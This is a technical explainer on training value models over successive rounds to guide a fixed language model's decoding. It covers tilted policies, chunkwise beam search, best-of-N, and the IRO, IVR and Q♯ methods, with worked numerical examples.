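# Training value models over successive rounds to guide language model decoding, and why the gains shrink

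## Steering a fixed language model with a value model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually change its behavior by training it further, which alters its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Guided decoding leaves the weights of this base model unchanged. While the base model writes, a second, often much smaller value model predicts how good the finished answer will be, and those predictions shift the choice of the next tokens. Researchers can train a value model once, on answers the base model wrote unaided, or over several rounds, each using text the base model wrote under the previous round's guidance. Repeated rounds improve the results, but in published experiments most of the gain comes from the early rounds.

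At each step, the base model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A decoding rule picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the rule picks the token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the chosen tokens' probabilities. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026) surveys the usual rules. Greedy search always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one, and a temperature setting makes the draw more or less random. These rules can make text more or less varied, but they use only the base model's probabilities, and a probable answer isn't necessarily a good one.

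Information about quality comes from a reward model. Its developers collect pairs of complete answers to the same prompt, record which answer people preferred in each pair, and train the model to give that answer the higher score. The standard loss for one pair is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer, y_l the other answer, r the score and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's.

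### Scoring an unfinished answer

Some early methods gave the reward model the unfinished answer at each step and favoured the token with the best score. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that this method is unsound, because training on complete answers leaves the scores of incomplete ones free to take any value. Their example is a reward model that gives zero to every unfinished answer and the correct score once the last token is in place. It ranks finished answers perfectly but provides no guidance while the answer is still incomplete.

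Real reward models do somewhat better than that. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut pairs of answers from a dialogue dataset to the same length and measured how often the reward model scored the opening of the preferred answer higher. It did so for 57% of pairs at five tokens and 60% at fifty, where chance would give 50%. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, since two answers can open with the same pleasantries and diverge much later, but 60% at fifty tokens is still a weak signal for choosing every word.

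Guidance needs a forecast instead. Call the prompt together with the tokens written so far a prefix, s, and call any rule that assigns probabilities to next tokens a policy, π. The value of the prefix under the policy is the expected final reward if π completes it:

V^π(s) = average of r(x, y) over the complete answers y that π writes starting from s

One could estimate this value by letting π finish the prefix a hundred times and averaging the rewards, but that is far too slow to do at every token. A value model learns to predict the average directly. When the reward is binary, such as safe or unsafe, the value is the probability that the finished answer will be safe, as Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) note in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*. Adding a token a to a prefix s makes a longer prefix, so the value of choosing a, written V(s,a), is the value of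 that longer prefix.

The superscript π matters because a prefix's value depends on the policy that completes it. The same clumsy opening has a higher value when a stronger model finishes it. Most work on value models scores a prefix by the average over its possible completions, but *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes using the best possible completion. By that measure, a prefix that leads to one excellent answer and ninety-nine bad ones would score well.

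### The tilted policy

Always taking the highest-valued token would soon lead to text that the base model would hardly ever write, with a likely loss of fluency and of other qualities that the reward does not measure. The usual remedy is a penalty on departing from the base model, in the form of the KL divergence:

KL(π‖π_base) = Σ_a π(a|s) · log( π(a|s) / π_base(a|s) )

It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves probability onto tokens that are rare under the base model. At each prefix the guided policy should then maximise

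Σ_a π(a|s) · V(s,a) − β · KL(π‖π_base)

where β sets the price of departure. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, proved that this objective has exactly one solution when V is the value under the base model:

π(a|s) ∝ π_base(a|s) · exp(V(s,a)/β)

This is the tilted policy. It keeps the base model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that rises with the token's value, and rescales the results to add up to one. A large β makes the factors nearly equal and the guidance weak. (Notation varies between papers, and several multiply the value by a coefficient where this formula divides.)

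Suppose a weak base model has written "The capital of Australia is" and has three candidate next tokens. "Sydney" is the most probable and usually leads to a wrong answer. "Canberra" is correct, and an answer that continues with "not" could be right or wrong. With β = 1, the three weights are 0.6·e¹ = 1.63, 0.3·e² = 2.22 and 0.1·e³ = 2.01. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probabilities in the fifth column.

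| | Value | Base model | β = 4 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| "not" | 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| "Canberra" | 3 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Average value | | 1.50 | 1.62 | 2.06 | 2.59 |
| KL divergence | | 0 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 1.06 |

Going from no guidance to β = 1 increases the average value by 0.56 and the KL divergence by 0.30. Halving β to 0.5 adds about as much value as the first step but more than twice as much divergence.

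Stronger guidance (a smaller β) also magnifies the value model's errors, because a token's weight grows exponentially with its estimated value. If the value model rates "Sydney" one point too high, the token's weight is multiplied by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 7.4 at β = 0.5. Einbinder and colleagues showed that if every value estimate is within η of the truth, at most tanh(η/2β) of the probability can end up on the wrong tokens. For errors of up to half a point, that limit is 24% at β = 1 and 46% at β = 0.5. Some error is normal. When Mudgal and colleagues tested their value models on pairs of finished answers, the easiest case, the models picked the preferred answer about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their training scores.

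### Decoding with values

The first of the two common decoders samples directly from the tilted policy. Scoring every token in a vocabulary of a hundred thousand would take too much computation, so the decoder takes the k most probable tokens under the base model, scores only those with the value model, reweights them and samples one. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses k = 20. It also describes a version that reduces computation by applying the value model only at every second or fourth token.

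The other decoder, chunkwise beam search, does not use the formula and only ranks candidates by their value scores. In *Aligning Frozen LLMs by Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the decoder holds K partial answers. At each step, the base model extends each of them in B different ways by a chunk of L tokens, the value model scores all K × B results, and the decoder keeps the best K. When the answers are complete, the decoder returns the one that the reward model scores highest. In the paper's summarisation experiments, K and B were both 4, so the value model scored sixteen candidates at each step. Because duplicates would take up places among the K, the decoder groups identical candidates and favours keeping candidates from different groups. Liu and colleagues use a close variant in which the value model also chooses the final answer.

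Beam search has no β, so how far it diverges from the base model depends on the number of candidates and the chunk length, since shorter chunks mean more frequent selection. Mudgal and colleagues used a version that keeps only one candidate at each step. They found that longer chunks, up to the 32 tokens they tried, gave more improvement for the same divergence.

Both decoders are worth using only if they improve on best-of-N, which needs no value model. Best-of-N samples N complete answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. The reward model scores only complete answers, as it was trained to do, and the KL divergence from the base model over the whole answer cannot exceed log N − (N−1)/N, which is 1.84 for 16 samples and only 3.86 for 128. These figures are totals for the answer, so they are not comparable with the per-token figures that many papers report. *Revisiting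 the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proved that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its answer, provided the base and reward models are reasonably good. If N is too large, best-of-N selects answers that exploit the reward model's errors, which is known as reward hacking.

Best-of-N wastes computation by finishing every answer, including those that went wrong in the first sentence. Zhang and colleagues calculated how much computation pruning partial answers could save if the values were exact. For a 128-token answer split into four chunks, with sixteen candidates at each step, best-of-N would have to generate 16³, or 4,096, times as many tokens for the same chance of finding the best answer. Actual savings are much smaller. When Mudgal and colleagues rewarded answers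 only for length, chunkwise selection among six candidates matched best-of-50. On helpfulness and summary quality, it beat the unguided base model but fell short of best-of-N. This may be because helpfulness is harder than length to predict from a half-written answer, which suggests that whether chunkwise selection is worth the added complexity depends on the value model's accuracy.

### Why guide instead of fine-tune

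Many people who want to change a model's behaviour cannot train it. The company that owns the weights may sell access only through an API, or the hardware may cost too much. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, point out that a value model can steer such a model without changing its weights. Chunkwise beam search needs only sampled continuations from the provider, whereas tilting also needs the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The value model can be far smaller than the model it guides. Zhang and colleagues used one with 7 billion parameters to guide a base model with 70 billion.

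Changing the objective also takes less work with a value model than with fine-tuning. Einbinder and colleagues note that developers must repeat fine-tuning whenever the objective or the base model changes, and that it can damage abilities the model already had. Mudgal and colleagues combined a value model for helpfulness with one for length, and could adjust the mixture at generation time. They also used a value model with larger base models that had not been involved in its training, and it still performed about as well as best-of-N.

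Guided decoding runs a second model for every answer, whereas fine-tuning takes a lot of computation once and adds none per answer. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, consulting the value model at every token took 2.7 times as long on summaries and 4.4 times as long on dialogue as consulting it at every fourth token, with no better results. Beam search also spends computation on chunks it discards. Guidance can select only among continuations that the base model proposes, so it can't reach an excellent answer that the base model would almost never begin. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) treats this as the fundamental limit of all sampling-based methods.

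### Rounds

One round consists of generating answers to a set of prompts, scoring them with the reward model and training a value model on the scores. In the first round the base model generates the answers without guidance, so the value model learns to predict the score an answer will get if the base model finishes it that way. These predictions become inaccurate once a value model guides decoding. In the Australian example, "not" had a value of 2 because the unguided base model often makes a mistake after it. If a value model also guided the tokens that follow, the sentence would name Canberra more often and the true value of "not" would be closer to 3. Guided decoding also produces prefixes that the base model seldom generates, so the first round's data contains few or no examples of them.

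A second round deals with both problems by generating answers with guidance switched on and training a new value model on them. Zhang and colleagues call their version of this loop Iterative Reweight-then-Optimize (IRO), and Liu and colleagues call theirs Iterative Value Refinement (IVR). The new value model may start from the previous one's weights or from scratch, and it may replace the previous model or work alongside it. The reward model that supplied the training scores is a doubtful measure of progress, since a rising score can mean better answers or better exploitation of the reward model's errors. Zhang and colleagues found that two or three rounds were often enough, and in the dialogue experiments of Liu and colleagues, the third round improved only a little on the second. The gains could shrink because the value model has nothing important left to learn or because the base model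 has no better continuations to propose.

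## Training the value model in the first round

The first round begins with a set of prompts and no value model. The base model writes one or more complete answers to each prompt without guidance, and the reward model scores them. The training program then splits every answer into its prefixes, one for each token, and labels each prefix with the score of the whole answer. A 200-token answer that scored 3 becomes 200 training examples, all with the label 3. Finally the value model, usually a pretrained language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, learns to predict these labels by minimising the squared error:

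L(θ) = average over answers of ½ · Σ_t ( V_θ(x, y_≤t) − r(x, y) )²

Here θ stands for the value model's weights and y_≤t for the first t tokens of the answer. Liu and colleagues used this loss in IVR, with four answers per prompt. The value model doesn't have to be trained on every prefix. In one experiment in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), the base model answered each of 50,000 prompts once, and the value model was trained on one random prefix of each answer.

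### Why copied scores work

A copied score can be badly wrong for an individual prefix. For example, if the base model writes an excellent opening but makes a mistake in the last sentence, the opening gets a low label. The method works because these errors average out.

In the Australian example, the prefix ending in "not" had a value of 2. Suppose the base model finishes it correctly half the time, for a reward of 3, and wrongly half the time, for a reward of 1. The value model sees labels of 3 and 1 but never 2. If it predicts v, its average squared error is

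½(3 − v)² + ½(1 − v)² = (v − 2)² + 1

which is smallest at v = 2, the true value. The same holds for any prefix s:

average of (r − v)² = (v − V^base(s))² + variance of r

The variance comes from the base model's random choices after the prefix, and no prediction can reduce it. The other term is zero only when v equals the value under the base model, so minimising the squared error moves v toward that value.

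Mudgal and colleagues proved a version of this for practical training. Under some regularity conditions, gradient descent on the copied scores converges to a stationary point of the loss that uses the true values. Small changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss at a stationary point, but the fit may still be poor, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an accurate value model.

The argument holds only if the base model itself wrote the continuations. *Length Value Model* (2026) notes that a finished answer's return is an unbiased sample of a prefix's value only for the policy that generated the answer. Sampling temperature matters too, because it changes the policy. Liu and colleagues and Han and colleagues both sampled their data at a temperature of 0.7, so strictly speaking their value models learned values for a slightly less random version of the base model.

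### Noise in the labels

An unbiased label can still be very noisy. In the example, the labels for "not" have a standard deviation of 1, which is as large as the difference in value between "not" and either alternative, so a single label isn't enough to tell which token is best. Averaging four independent labels would reduce the typical error to 0.5, and averaging a hundred would reduce it to 0.1.

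Real training data rarely contains such averages. After a dozen or so tokens, almost every prefix is unique, and with one answer per prompt it has only one label. The value model therefore has to learn from similar prefixes in answers to other prompts. A 200-token answer provides 200 examples, but they help less than their number suggests because they all have the same score. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that prefixes in one answer get nearly identical supervision even when some are much closer to a solution than others. On a mathematics problem, the value model must learn from these scores both what the right answer is and how the base model tends to go wrong.

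A value model trained on copied scores may predict an answer's score fairly well and still be useless for choosing between possible next tokens. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way tended to give nearly the same value to every token in an answer after the first few.

Checking a value model therefore requires better labels than the ones it was trained on. Han and colleagues took half-finished answers, had the base model complete each one ten times, and used the average reward as the label. Value models with lower error against these labels also led to higher rewards when used to guide decoding.

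### Earlier ways to score a prefix

Researchers developed most of the alternatives to this recipe between 2021 and 2024. The simplest leaves out value training. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text. For each of the most probable next tokens, the decoder adds the base model's score for the token to w times the reward model's score for the resulting prefix, where w is an adjustable weight. In dialogue, this increased the average reward by about 20% over greedy search, as measured by the same reward model used for guidance. The reward rose with w up to a point, then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspected that strong guidance favoured short-term reward, which fits the weakness of reward models on incomplete answers.

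Copying the final label to every prefix is an older idea. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, wanted text with a yes-or-no property, such as formality. They labelled each prefix according to whether the finished text had the property and trained a classifier on the results. By Bayes' rule,

P(token | prefix, property) ∝ P(property | prefix + token) · P(token | prefix)

The base model supplies the last factor, and the classifier supplies the one before it. This is the tilted policy with β = 1 and the logarithm of the classifier's probability as the value. In one test, the system had to complete Shakespearean couplets with a line in the right metre that rhymed and ended a sentence. The system trained on 10 million samples from GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, and succeeded 44% of the time. A fine-tuned model succeeded 21% of the time, and the unguided model never succeeded.

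Controlled Decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, extended the recipe to numerical rewards by using the squared error. They also tested a second kind of label, which they called CD-Q. A finished answer keeps its reward as its label, but the label of an unfinished prefix is the average of the value model's own estimates one token later:

Σ_a π_base(a|s) · V_θ(s,a)

For "The capital of Australia is", this gives 0.6·1 + 0.3·2 + 0.1·3 = 1.5. The label no longer depends on which token comes next in the sampled answer, and the training text can come from any source, because the formula averages over the base model's choices. However, the value model learns partly from its own estimates, so an error at one prefix can spread to earlier ones.

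When Mudgal and colleagues rewarded length, CD-Q predicted the length of finished answers with much less noise than the copied-score version did. They suspected this was why CD-Q matched best-of-N in chunkwise selection while the other version did not. On human preferences, however, the two were about equally accurate at picking the better of two finished answers.

Han and colleagues combined the two kinds of label in Value Augmented Sampling (VAS). They used TD(λ), a temporal-difference learning algorithm that labels each prefix with a weighted average of the value model's estimates at later prefixes and the final reward. At λ = 1 the label is the final reward alone, as in the copied-score recipe. At λ = 0 it is the estimate one token later. Han and colleagues mostly used λ = 0.95. Without discounting, the final reward then has about 38% of the weight in the label for a prefix twenty tokens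 from the end, and less than 1% for one a hundred tokens from the end. In their dialogue experiment, VAS achieved more reward than the λ = 1 version for the same KL divergence. Setting λ to 0 made summaries slightly worse.

Value models can also come from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for fine-tuning a language model on rewards. PPO trains a value model, called the critic, alongside the language model, and developers usually discard the critic afterwards. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) kept the critic and used it to guide the fine-tuned model through a tree search, which explores several continuations before choosing each token. On a task that required text with a given sentiment, this raised the success rate by 34 percentage points for positive text and 26 for negative text, compared with sampling from the same fine-tuned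 model.

A PPO critic can already score unfinished text, and its training data came from the model it will guide. But it's available only to someone who has run PPO and saved the critic. It predicts the reward minus PPO's penalties for departing from the original model. Its estimates apply to the fine-tuned model, so using it to guide the original model would mean using values for a different policy.

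Liu and colleagues compared three of these methods in their IVR experiments, using chunkwise beam search. On summaries, the unguided base model had an average reward of 3.2. ARGS raised it to 3.55, FUDGE to 4.05 and VAS to 4.15. On dialogue, ARGS reached 2.1 and the other two about 2.7. Training a value model made much more difference than the choice between copied scores and temporal differences. The same reward model produced both the training scores and these figures, so some of the trained value models' advantage could come from exploiting its errors.

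### Newer prefix labels

Hu and colleagues tested the value of training with a held-out judge. They also tried to stop value models from giving every token the same score. Their alternative loss requires only that the average prediction over an answer match its reward:

( (1/T) · Σ_t V_θ(x, y_≤t) − r(x, y) )²

where T is the answer's length in tokens. The table shows the judge's average scores for two small base models on harmful requests and on general instructions, with 100 prompts of each kind. Higher is better.

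| Base model and prompts | No guidance | ARGS | Copied scores | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful | −6.47 | −3.51 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful | −21.17 | −17.34 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, general | 1.81 | −9.57 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general | −17.96 | −18.05 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

Compared with unguided decoding, ARGS made answers to general instructions worse, while both kinds of trained value model improved them. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of value training, because ARGS used smaller reward models than the one that scored the training data. The reward model that judged the answers also belongs to the same family as the one used in training, so the two may share some errors.

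The new loss did better than copied scores in all four cases, but it isn't clear why. Hu and colleagues argue that it gives more faithful value estimates, yet the loss doesn't determine the value of any individual prefix. For an answer with two prefixes and a reward of 2, predictions of 2 and 2 have zero loss, and so do 0 and 4, or −10 and 14. The model's sensible estimates must therefore come from its architecture and training. Hu and colleagues also trained on existing datasets rather than on samples from the base models, so even their copied-score model estimated how well the writers of those datasets would finish an answer.

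Xie and colleagues, who measured how poorly reward models rank short openings, took their labels from preference pairs. They cut both answers in each pair at random points and trained a model to score the preferred answer's opening higher. They dropped pairs of openings that an existing reward model ranked in the opposite order and gave more weight to those it ranked correctly with high confidence. The resulting scores rank openings but don't estimate the base model's average reward.

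Manvi and colleagues kept the usual target but gave the value model several other answers to the same prompt, along with their rewards, as input when scoring a prefix. These show what a good answer looks like and how the policy tends to behave. Accuracy improved as the number of answers grew. The method is meant for training a language model, where such answers are already available. A decoder would first have to generate and score several complete answers to the user's prompt, and it could then return the best of those instead.

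### Wrong labels

Even a value model that has learned V^base perfectly is a flawed guide, because V^base assumes the base model will finish the answer alone, but the value model will keep guiding it.

A worked example in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* shows how this can reverse a choice. After prefix A, the base model writes an ending worth 6 half the time and one worth −6 the other half. After prefix B, it always writes an ending worth 4. The base-model values are 0 for A and 4 for B, so a first-round value model scores B higher. But suppose the value model can tell A's two endings apart as soon as they diverge. The tilted policy would then choose the good ending more often, and the average reward after A would be 6·tanh(6/β), which is 2.8 at β = 12 and 5.4 under the stronger guidance of β = 4. B is still better at β = 12, but at β = 4 A is better and the first-round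 labels rank the two prefixes in the wrong order.

More samples from the base model would only bring the estimate for A closer to 0.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Han and colleagues argue that values from the base model are sufficient, with no need to alternate between updating the policy and the value model, because they assume the base model needs only a small change. Liu and colleagues hold that guidance should use values under the optimal policy, and that the base model is a poor substitute. The example suggests that how much this matters depends on how strong the guidance is. The proof that the tilted policy is optimal does not resolve the disagreement, because the objective that policy maximises scores each token as if the base model would write everything after it.

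*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* proposes best-completion values, which avoid this dependence on the base model. The value model learns them by matching each prefix's value to that of its best next token, so prefix A would get a value of 6. This is too high whenever guidance fails to find the best ending, which sometimes happens when it samples tokens at random or uses imperfect values. The correct label for A is between the average value of its endings and the value of the best one.

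### Missing prefixes

The other fault is that the value model is trained on prefixes from the base model but used on prefixes from the guided policy. Suppose guidance doubles the probability of the chosen token at each of ten points in an answer. The guided policy then produces the resulting prefix about a thousand times as often as the base model does, so a first-round dataset may contain nothing like it. The value model must extrapolate, and the decoder will favour any prefix whose value the model overestimates.

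Han and colleagues saw a form of this problem when they tested a model that output values for all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary at once. Rare tokens appeared so rarely in training that their values were close to arbitrary, and results improved a lot when the decoder chose only among the most probable tokens. Han and colleagues expected less trouble from an ordinary value model, which takes the candidate token as input and can generalize from similar text. Restricting the decoder to probable tokens also keeps each step close to the training data, though many small departures can still add up over a long answer.

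Training can sometimes succeed even when the data contains few examples of the desired output. The couplet data that Yang and Klein used contained almost no correct couplets, but their system still learned to complete them. They trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, so each predictor could learn its part from text that failed on the others. A quality that is harder to split into separate parts, such as helpfulness, may be harder to extrapolate.

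Liu and colleagues found that on summaries, ARGS, FUDGE and VAS all began to lose reward once guidance pushed the KL divergence above 0.4. Missing prefixes, wrong labels, or ordinary noise that stronger guidance magnifies would each explain the decline. Liu and colleagues attribute it to a single "distributional gap", which covers both the missing prefixes and the wrong labels.

The two problems need different fixes. If the guided policy completes prefixes from the base model, the labels become correct for that policy, but the value model still isn't trained on unfamiliar prefixes. Having the base model complete prefixes from the guided policy provides the right prefixes, but the labels are wrong. Training CD-Q on guided text also produces wrong labels, because they always average over the base model's next tokens.

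In a second round, the guided policy writes whole answers, which changes both the prefixes and the labels. The new labels are correct for that policy, but training on them produces a new value model and therefore a new guided policy, which will finish the same prefixes differently. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes the same dependence on the policy in reinforcement learning, where the language model's weights change, and recommends refreshing the value model with recent outputs.

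## How later rounds build on earlier ones

After two rounds, a developer has two value models, each trained on answers from a different policy. IRO keeps both and adds their predictions. IVR, on the most likely reading of its paper, keeps only the newer one. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same target in every round, so later rounds only make the estimate of that target more accurate. Even with perfect value models, the three methods would produce three different policies from the same base model, reward and β.

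### A two-token example

Suppose the base model starts its answer with *a* or *b*, each half the time. Answers that start with *b* always get a reward of 0.3. After *a*, the model writes *c* with probability 0.2 and gets a reward of 1; otherwise it writes *d* and gets 0. The base model's average reward is 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.25. Always writing *ac* would give the highest average reward. Let β be 0.2, so the tilted policy multiplies each value by 5 before taking the exponential. Suppose also that every value model is exact.

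Round one is the same in IRO and IVR. The value model learns V_0, the values under the base model, which are 0.2 for *a*, 0.3 for *b*, 1 for *ac* and 0 for *ad*. The weights for the first token are 0.5 · e¹ = 1.36 for *a* and 0.5 · e^1.5 = 2.24 for *b*, so the guided policy starts with *a* 38% of the time. After *a*, the weights are 0.2 · e⁵ = 29.7 for *c* and 0.8 for *d*, so the policy picks *c* 97% of the time. The average reward rises to 0.55.

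All of that gain comes from the second token. The guided policy starts with *a* less often than the base model does, because the value of 0.2 for *a* doesn't account for later guidance, which raises it to 0.97.

Strengthening the guidance in round one by lowering β wouldn't correct the mistake. At β = 0.05, only 12% of answers start with *a* and the average reward is 0.38. As β approaches zero, the average reward falls to 0.3. Zhou and colleagues proved that the same kind of failure occurs in a similar tree, where one branch always gives a reward of 0.1 and the other gives a reward of 1 in 5% of cases. With base-model values, the decoder ends up always taking the first branch. Unlike a smaller β, a second round can help because it changes the values.

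### IRO adds value models

Each round of IRO looks for a policy that improves on the previous round's guided policy while staying close to it. Zhang and colleagues measure the improvement on prefixes that the previous policy writes, since those are the ones they can sample. That measure is reliable only if the new policy writes similar prefixes, so they limit the KL divergence between the two policies. The solution has the same form as the tilted policy, with the previous policy in place of the base model:

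π_1 ∝ π_base · exp(V_0/β_0)

π_2 ∝ π_1 · exp(V_1/β_1)

V_1 is the value under π_1. Substituting the first line into the second gives π_2 ∝ π_base · exp(V_0/β_0 + V_1/β_1), and repeating the substitution gives the policy after t rounds:

π_t ∝ π_base · exp( Σ_{i<t} V_i/β_i )

Nobody has to store the intermediate policies. The base model and the t value models are enough to reproduce them. The first round follows the usual recipe of unguided answers and copied scores. Each later round goes as follows:

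1. The base model answers a fresh sample of prompts, guided by the sum of all the value models so far.
2. The reward model scores these answers.
3. A new value model learns from the new answers only and joins the sum.

In the example, V_1 is 0.97 for *a* and 0.3 for *b*. The sums are 1.17 and 0.6, and the guided policy now starts with *a* 95% of the time. For the second token, both value models assign 1 to *c* and 0 to *d*, so the gap between their sums is twice as large as before and the policy picks *c* 99.98% of the time. The average reward is 0.96. It rises to 0.999 after a third round and approaches 1 with further rounds.

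The mistaken value of 0.2 stays in the sum. It puts *a* 0.1 behind *b*, but each later value model puts *a* about 0.7 ahead, so the mistake has less influence as rounds accumulate.

A larger β makes the policy move less in each round. Zhang and colleagues set β to 1 throughout their summarisation experiments, but they report that increasing it from round to round can make the improvement more stable. Their convergence theorem allows β to grow with the square root of the round number. The total strength of guidance, 1/β_0 + 1/β_1 + …, then still grows without limit, so the reward in the example would approach 1, but more slowly. If β doubled every round, the total could never exceed twice its first term, and the reward would stop short of 1.

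This formula describes sampling from the tilted policy, but IRO decodes with chunkwise beam search. When the βs are equal, ranking candidates by the sum of their values gives the same order as ranking them by the average. An extra value model therefore changes which candidates rank first, but it doesn't strengthen the guidance as it does in the formula. In practice, IRO is closer to averaging the value models, with the oldest, which was trained on unguided text, given the same weight as the others.

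Beam search also changes the training labels. In the published pseudocode, the decoder returns only the candidate that the reward model scores highest, and that answer goes into the next round's data. An answer that starts with *a* will then usually appear in the data only if it ends in *c*, because *ad* scores lower than any answer that starts with *b*. The label for *a* would be close to 1 even if guidance after *a* were weak. These labels reflect the whole search, including the reward model's final choice, and they're higher than the average reward of the answers the guided policy might write.

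A search that is too narrow could also prevent correction. If the decoder kept a single candidate after the first token, it would always keep *b*, and the second round's training data would contain no answers that start with *a*. The wider, more varied beam that Zhang and colleagues use makes this less likely.

Each round adds a value model that the decoder has to hold in memory and run on each candidate, while the base model still generates the same number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues used value models of 7 billion parameters to guide a base model of 8 billion. After three rounds, value models of that size would total 21 billion parameters.

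### IVR replaces the value model

In the main text of their paper, Liu and colleagues define the guided policy by tilting the original base model with the current value model alone. The old value model only helps generate the answers that the current one learns from.

In the example, the second value model gives 0.97 for *a* and 0.3 for *b*. Without the old value of 0.2 in the sum, the policy starts with *a* 97% of the time, slightly more often than under IRO. It picks *c* 97% of the time, as in round one, which is less often than under IRO because only one value model raises its probability. The average reward is 0.95.

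A third round changes nothing. The second token's probabilities did not change between rounds one and two, so the value of *a* is still 0.97 and the new value model is identical to the old one. With exact values, replacement always settles in this way, working backwards from the last token to the first. A finished answer's value is its reward in every round, so the choice of the last token is final after round one. The values one token earlier are then fixed, so the choice of the second-to-last token is final after round two, and so on. An answer of T tokens therefore settles after at most T rounds.

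The pseudocode in the same paper instead ends each round with π_base ← π_Vθ, which replaces the base model with the guided policy. Read literally, this update makes the next round tilt an already tilted policy, so the values add up exactly as they do in IRO with a constant β. The average reward in the example would then be 0.96 after two rounds and approach 1 in later rounds.

The literal reading is probably wrong, because it would require the old value models at decoding time and the pseudocode returns only one value function. Liu and colleagues also write elsewhere that their method gradually replaces the policy that collects the data. The instruction makes sense if it only determines which policy generates the next round's answers. Still, implementing the pseudocode literally would produce a version of IRO.

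From the second round on, Liu and colleagues sampled answers from the tilted policy with a coefficient of 2 (β = 0.5 here). They then evaluated the value model at many guidance strengths and with beam search. The final decoder is therefore rarely the policy whose values the model learned, so some of the mismatch that the second round was meant to remove comes back.

Liu and colleagues explain the benefit of successive rounds by coverage, meaning how well the training answers include the prefixes that an optimal policy would write. They argue that a guided policy favours high rewards, so its answers should resemble the optimal policy's more than the base model's do. They call this discussion informal, and the example shows where it can fail. After round one, the share of answers that start with *a* drops from 50% to 38%, although any good policy would start with *a* most of the time. Coverage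 of the complete answer *ac* does improve, from 10% to 37%. Guided answers cover good continuations better only where the previous value model's estimates for them were already right.

### Q♯ keeps the target fixed

Q♯ starts from an objective for the whole answer: the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, added up over all tokens. The best policy under this objective is again a tilt of the base model, but the value in the exponent has to account for the penalties that later tokens will incur. For any prefix s, that value is

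V⋆(s) = β · log( average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions of s )

The formula can be derived by working backwards from a finished answer, where V⋆ is the reward. One token earlier, V⋆ is the highest achievable value of reward minus penalty, which equals β · log of the average of exp(V⋆/β) over the base model's next tokens. Dividing by β and taking exponentials shows that exp(V⋆/β) at a prefix is the average of exp(V⋆/β) one token later. Repeating this step until every answer is complete gives exp(V⋆/β) as the average of exp(reward/β) over the base model's complete answers from that prefix. This works because a prefix and its next token fully determine the longer prefix.

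The formula for the target contains only the base model and the reward, so the target stays the same even if the guided policy changes from round to round.

In the example, V⋆ is 0.2 · log(0.2 · e⁵ + 0.8) = 0.68 for *a* and 0.3 for *b*. The policy starts with *a* 87% of the time and, after *a*, picks *c* 97% of the time, for an average reward of 0.89. One exact round is enough because the formula can be computed from unguided answers alone.

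Further rounds are useful only because real value models aren't exact, and are least accurate on prefixes that the base model seldom writes. Zhou and colleagues collect data for those prefixes as follows:

1. Choose a random point in the answer.
2. Let the current guided policy write up to that point.
3. Let the base model finish the answer without guidance, and score it.
4. Store every prefix from that point onward, together with the score.
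5. After a batch of such answers, refit the value model to the data from all rounds.

Q♯ needs unguided endings, which would give the wrong labels for IRO or IVR. It leaves out the prefixes before the switching point because guided tokens follow them.

Q♯'s fixed target also makes it safe to pool data from different rounds, because old labels are as good as new ones. If IVR combined equal numbers of answers from its first two rounds, the labels for *a* would average 0.2 in the older data and 0.97 in the newer. The value model would learn 0.53, which is right for neither policy.

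Zhou and colleagues train the value model to predict the distribution of rewards, then calculate V⋆ from it. If the model predicted exp(r/β) directly, the labels in the example would be 148 for a reward of 1 and 1 for a reward of 0, so a few successes would dominate the loss. When answers are either right or wrong, the distribution is given by the probability of success, p, and V⋆ = β · log(p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p). For other rewards, the model predicts the probability that the reward falls in each of several ranges. Because β is used only after training, one model works for any strength of guidance.

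For *a*, p is 0.2, which is also the value IRO and IVR learn in round one. They convert it to a weight of e^(5 · 0.2) = 2.7, while Q♯ converts it to 0.2 · e⁵ + 0.8 = 30.5. All three methods give *b* a weight of 4.5. A value model that captures how rewards vary, as well as their average, can therefore get much of what IRO and IVR achieve in round two from the first round's data.

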